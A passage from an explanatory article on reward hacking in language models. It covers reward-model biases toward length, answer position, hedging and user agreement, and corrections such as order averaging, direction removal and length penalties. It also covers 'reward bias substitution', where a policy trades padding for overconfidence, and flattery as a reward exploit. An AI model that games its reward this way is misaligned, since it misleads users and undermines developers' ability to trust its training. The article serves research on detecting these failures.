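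Their case also depends on how precisely one describes the exploit. Their penalties for stories include three for excessive length and one for stakes that rise to a cosmic scale. Someone who knew that the reward model came from people's votes on short stories might have predicted longer stories with grander stakes, but not the word "galactic". Such a general forecast is still useful if testers can measure what it predicts. They can easily measure length before training, but would struggle to write a test for "grander stakes" without examples. Other habits on the list, such as stray foreign characters in the middle of sentences or villains who give up their position after one short speech, would have been hard to foresee at any level of detail.

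### Harm that comes from repetition

"Okay" appears in two cells because a single reply that opens with it is no worse than one that opens with "Right" or "I see". Baldo and colleagues say the opening becomes a problem only when most replies share it.

ChatGPT developed a similar habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, its models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors with GPT-5.1. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" in an answer "harmless, even charming". Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's release, and that by the time of GPT-5.4 some users were complaining that the word came up in "almost every conversation".

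OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, so a tester might have expected whimsical metaphors, but probably not goblins in particular.

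These habits resemble conventions in one respect. Many other openings or creatures would have done as well in any single answer, and the one that spread depended on details of the reward. The effect of repetition is the opposite, however. Suppose there are several equally good openings and a share $s_i$ of replies uses opening $i$. If readers' annoyance with an opening is proportional to how often they meet it, the average annoyance is proportional to

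$$\sum_i s_i^2.$$

The sum of the squared shares is 0.25 when four openings are used equally, about 0.41 when "Okay" takes 60 per cent and the other three share the rest equally, and 1 when every reply opens with "Okay". For drivers choosing a side of the road, the same sum is the probability that two who meet have chosen the same side. Drivers want this probability to be as high as possible, unlike readers, who want the sum for openings to be low.

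Lewis's fourth clause requires that everyone want the last exceptions to conform. It fails here because when nearly all replies open with "Okay", a reader would rather the next one didn't. The choice of word may be arbitrary, but repeating it constantly doesn't solve a coordination problem for anyone.

Repetition is also hard to describe as a scoring error. The earlier decomposition gives each response its own true reward, $q(x,y)$, but the harm from repetition comes from the set of responses as a whole. Suppose readers slightly prefer a friendly opening in any single response. A reward model that captured this preference perfectly would score every response correctly, but strong optimization against it could still produce the same opening every time.

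Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies. The reward model was given the earlier replies, so it could in principle have penalized a repeated "Okay", but the benchmark score still fell as the reward rose. The penalties from that run cover stacked questions and menus of options, but not filler openings. Even with all four replies, a reward model that is given only one conversation can't detect that thousands of other users are also reading about goblins, or that nearly every story is galactic.

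## Which remedy fits which kind of error

Evolving penalties deal with an exploit after it has appeared, but developers who know what kind of error an evaluator makes can act earlier. If the exploit is a private convention, research on coordination suggests varying the partner or averaging over the task's symmetries. If it comes from a bias that evaluators share, developers have to correct the evaluator or the data it learned from.

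### Answer order

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, and changing the letter in the answer to match, doesn't change which answer is right. An evaluator whose verdict depends on the order is therefore making an error, and we can establish that without human judgements.

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for this position bias. They placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and measured how often each model gave it the highest score. They reported deviations in accuracy across positions of 2 to 28 per cent. The largest, a standard deviation of 27.7 points, was for the 2023 DeBERTa model on maths problems. Skywork's Llama-based model had a deviation of 7.6 points on the same problems and 0.8 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last.

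Because order is a symmetry, averaging can remove its influence completely. Let $g$ be a reordering of the options, applied to both the question $x$ and the answer $y$, and let $G$ be the set of all reorderings. The true reward satisfies $q(gx,gy)=q(x,y)$. Define the averaged score as

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} r(gx,gy).$$

If someone reorders the question before scoring it, the sum contains the same terms in a different sequence, so $\bar r$ doesn't change.

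Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 points to whichever of four answers is in position A. A wrong answer at A with a true quality of 0.5 then scores 1.1 and beats a correct answer at D, which scores 1.0. If each answer takes each position once, both get an average bonus of 0.15, and the correct answer wins by 1.15 to 0.65. Four rotations are enough when the bonus depends only on position. Averaging over all 24 orders also covers any other effect of order.

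Fein and colleagues did not test order averaging, but its guarantee follows from the arithmetic. It uses the same idea as Other-Play's random relabelling of levers, and it works just as well on a bias that every evaluator shares, such as the newer models' preference for the first option. It removes only the influence of order, so a reward model that prefers a wrong answer in every position will still prefer it after averaging. An option such as "both A and B" also breaks the symmetry unless someone rewrites it for each order.

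Shuffling the options in the training data uses the same symmetry. Mishra and colleagues did this, and it kept their small model from simply choosing A.

### Why length and flattery can't be averaged away

Averaging over orders is harmless because the true reward is the same for every order. A padded answer and a short one have different true rewards. In the earlier example, the three reward models gave the short answer 1.0 on average and the padded one 1.3, although the true rewards were 1.0 and 0.8. Averaging the two scores would give both answers 1.15. The evaluator would no longer favour padding, but it would score the two answers equally even though the padded one is worse for the reader.

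For flattery, the same averaging could easily do more harm than good. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, reward models scored corrections above agreement with a false belief, and averaging the two scores would discard that correct preference.

Sycophancy has an approximate symmetry in the prompt. A user's liking for a poem doesn't change how good the poem is, so an assistant's rating shouldn't depend on whether the user said they like it. Gaebler and colleagues use this to grade sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt. This method exposes ratings that follow the user's opinion, but it can't determine how much warmth or praise a reply should contain. It also fails when the user's opinion is useful evidence, as when someone correctly suggests an answer that the model would have missed.

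Averaging over evaluators does not make up for a missing symmetry. By the earlier formula for a panel's error, adding evaluators shrinks only the error specific to each evaluator. If the shared and specific errors each have variance 1, the total error variance is 2 for a single evaluator and 1.25 for a panel of four, and it stays above 1 however large the panel is.

| Error | Averaging over symmetric versions | Averaging over evaluators |
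|---|---|---|
| All evaluators favour the first option | Removes it | Leaves it |
| One evaluator favours "Certainly" over "Of course" | Removes it | Shrinks it |
| All evaluators favour padding | Not possible | Leaves it |

Real exploits often mix the two kinds of error. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave in to user disagreement 34.1 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 67.6 per cent after training against one reward model, and 49.8 per cent after training against the average of several. Average summary length rose from 142 tokens to 341 with one reward model and to 219 with several. The ensembles therefore prevented more than half of each increase, but not all of it, much as the earlier ensemble experiments would suggest.

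### Removing a direction from the reward model

What averaging leaves behind needs a correction aimed at the bias itself. Fein and colleagues make theirs inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collected these lists for wordy and concise versions of the same correct solutions, averaged each group, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that separates wordy text from concise text. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along it:

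$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, this correction changes it to $w\cdot h-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. When the reward model favours wordiness, $w\cdot p$ is positive and the correction lowers the scores of wordy answers relative to concise ones; when the model penalizes wordiness, $w\cdot p$ is negative and the correction raises them. The same procedure can therefore correct opposite biases in different models.

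The table's wordiness columns show how often a reward model scored a wordy correct solution above an incorrect one, and its hedging columns show how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

| Reward model | Wordy solution, before (%) | After (%) | Loss from hedging, before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
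| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model's accuracy ended up near chance because its apparent skill had come from a bias towards long answers. Removing a bias doesn't give a reward model the ability to judge mathematics. For the four newer models, accuracy on the wordy solutions moved towards accuracy on the concise ones, though only slightly for Skywork's Llama-based model.

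A reward model should prefer direct answers on questions it gets right and hedged answers on questions it gets wrong. The correction for hedging mostly produced this pattern, rather than indifference. Afterwards, all five models still preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the options correctly. On questions they got wrong, they preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question collection.

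Removing the position directions reduced position bias less reliably. On the maths problems, it cut the DeBERTa model's deviation from 27.7 points to 4.3 but left the Llama-based Skywork model's at about 7.6. Order averaging is the better remedy here because it doesn't depend on how a particular model represents position.

The method worked poorly on the bias towards agreeing with the user. On a collection of reasoning tasks, it reduced how often Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a wrong suggestion from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions that the model had got wrong by itself, it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On maths problems, AllenAI's model got worse in both respects, following wrong suggestions more often (88.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.6) and correct ones less often (27.6 per cent, down from 96.3). Fein and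 colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful information. A reward model that can't solve a problem benefits from a hint from a user who can, and a single direction doesn't separate using such a hint from deference.

The corrections reduced general accuracy very little. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1 per cent before any correction and 69.3 after the length correction. The formal test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on that benchmark's leaderboard, so passing it is weak evidence that accuracy was preserved. Results from best-of-64 selection are more relevant to training, and there average accuracy on maths problems rose slightly with the length correction, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

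Li and colleagues intervene earlier, while the reward model is still learning. A small second network tries to predict a named attribute, such as which response in a pair is longer, from the reward model's internal representation. The training objective rewards correct predictions of human preferences and penalizes any information about the attribute:

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\text{prompt and responses})-\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\text{attribute}).$$

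Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mutual information also captures nonlinear dependence, so the method can catch patterns that a single direction would miss. Li and colleagues report that it reduced biases involving length, format and sycophancy and improved the policies trained afterwards. But if longer answers really are more informative on average, a score made independent of length also loses some information about quality.

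### Fixing the sign of a reward

Sometimes developers don't know how large a reward or penalty should be but are sure of its direction. Gaebler and colleagues build this knowledge into the reward. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately graded behaviours, and kept 89 for their experiments. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its grades,

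$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y),$$

where $s_k$ is the grade for behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. In the sign-constrained version, desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The preference data still determine the sizes. The positive weight on sycophancy that Gemma's rankings had produced would be impossible under this rule.

In the main experiment, the team changed the sycophancy weight by hand and trained models on the responses that scored best under the new reward. The models rated poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after a user said they liked or disliked the work. As the penalty grew, the gap between ratings of liked and disliked work narrowed substantially, and it also narrowed for written arguments, which the training had left out. The sign-constrained reward gave qualitatively similar results.

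A second experiment suggests that the choice of graded behaviours can matter more than the constraint. The team altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured job recommendations matching gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, but those trained with the graded behaviours mostly didn't, whether or not the signs were constrained. One graded behaviour was treating people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so no weight could directly reward following the stereotype.

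Constraining the weight on one behaviour can still raise the weight on a correlated one. Suppose annotators' choices reflect a weight of 0.2 on warmth and 0.3 on flattery, and that each extra unit of warmth comes with half a unit of flattery on average. If the constraint holds the weight on flattery at zero, a least-squares fit gives warmth a weight of $0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.35$, which is higher than the annotators' 0.2. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours missing from their list could likewise become substitutes. They selected responses from fixed pools, so their experiments don't show what a policy would find if it kept searching for new ways to score well.

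### A length penalty that changed something else

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when a policy does keep searching. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against Skywork's Llama-based reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

They used $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At the highest setting, every extra hundred tokens cost eight points.

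| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident while getting fewer open-ended questions right. Its confidence became less informative too, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. How often the policy gave in to users didn't change significantly either.

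Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. After one exploitable feature is removed from the reward, training still pushes the policy to raise its score, so the policy exploits another feature. Confidence is a plausible substitute for length because this reward model already scored hedged answers lower, and hedges add words, so the length penalty further encouraged the policy to drop them.

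Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that it caused them in the same way. Shorter answers may be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning, and the rise of 0.04 in stated confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. A run that penalized both length and confidence would help to test this. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, this reward model already penalized wordy solutions, so the experiment shows what a length penalty can do, but not necessarily what would happen if the penalty corrected a reward model that overrates length.

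### What a fixed test set can't show

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses, such as a reward model benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues instead classify what may happen after training, by comparing a policy trained with the correction to one trained without it.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
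| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score computed on a fixed test distribution can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The proof holds the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test distribution constant and varies only the starting policy. All the test scores stay the same, but the four starting policies constructed in the proof lead to four different outcomes.

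A smaller example shows why. Suppose there are three kinds of response, and a correction removes a bonus of 0.6 for length.

| Response | True quality | Score before correction | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Short and careful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short and overconfident | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

One starting policy produces padded and careful responses equally often and never an overconfident one. Under the exponential formula with $\beta=0.1$, its average quality after training is 0.80 without the correction and 0.98 with it. Another policy starts with 50 per cent padded, 40 per cent careful and 10 per cent overconfident responses. Its average quality after training is 0.79 without the correction and 0.62 with it, because the correction raises the share of overconfident responses from 3 to 61 per cent. Without the correction, padded responses score higher than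 overconfident ones, which keeps overconfident responses rare. No benchmark for the reward model could distinguish the two cases, because its results don't depend on which policy will be trained.

The theorem is narrower than it may sound. A tester who knew the true rewards would notice that the reward model overrates overconfident responses, and could correct that as well. What the tester couldn't know is whether the remaining error will do any harm. Responses drawn from the actual starting policy would help further, since the effect of ideal training on any feature $f$ is a reweighted average over them:

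$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[f\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

In practice the estimate breaks down when training makes very rare responses common, because the sample may contain none of them.

A second theorem is that measuring true quality and every other unwanted feature in the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the categories, but it specifies the evidence a developer should collect.

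None of the 30 published mitigations that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed provides that evidence. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another 12, the papers reported that the trained policy had improved but didn't track a stated set of other unwanted features. For the remaining 13, the papers didn't measure the change in the policy's true quality. Many of these methods may work, but the published results don't rule out substitution.

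The five include the removal of linear directions, which several of the same researchers had developed. When they tested it again, it improved true quality with four of the five reward models. They also tested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across a mixed set of prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But this pooled figure hid a new bias among responses to the same prompt, where all four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had taken. On maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n selection fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

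### Exploits that are linked

Substitution is possible because exploitable features are related. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* trains a "hacker" policy against an "auditor", a small classifier that learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal representation. The paper also tests whether auditors trained on one type of exploit can recognize another. Transfer between flattery and excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer between either of these and cheating on programming tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

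The transfer also helped in training, where the auditor's verdict can be used to scale down the reward of suspicious responses. An auditor trained only on length exploits reduced the rate of sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 per cent, while one trained on sycophancy reduced it to 38.4 per cent. An auditor trained on sycophancy also shortened responses from 347 tokens to 178, compared with 162 for one trained on length exploits.

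So a developer who knows about only one of these biases may get some protection against the other. The auditors may have learned a general sign that a response scores higher than its quality justifies, or merely that flattering and padded responses have similar wording. Whatever they learned doesn't extend to every exploit, since the results for programming were weak.

A link between two features doesn't show how the policy will change when one of them is no longer rewarded. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In their own training runs, a length penalty measurably changed confidence but not sycophancy,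 which one might have expected to increase because agreeing takes fewer words.

Knowing about a bias in advance is still a large advantage. A tester can write matched pairs for length or hedging before training begins, measure the reward model's error, and choose a correction of about the right size. No one could have done that for "galactic". But the measurement describes the reward model before the correction, and it covers only the features the tester thought of.

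Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimizing against it, through best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They would measure length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, regardless of which one the correction targeted. They concede that a clean result would rule out the policy replacing one exploit with another only among the features measured. A policy that stopped padding its replies and instead began each one with "Okay" would pass, unless someone also searched its outputs for patterns that had become more common.
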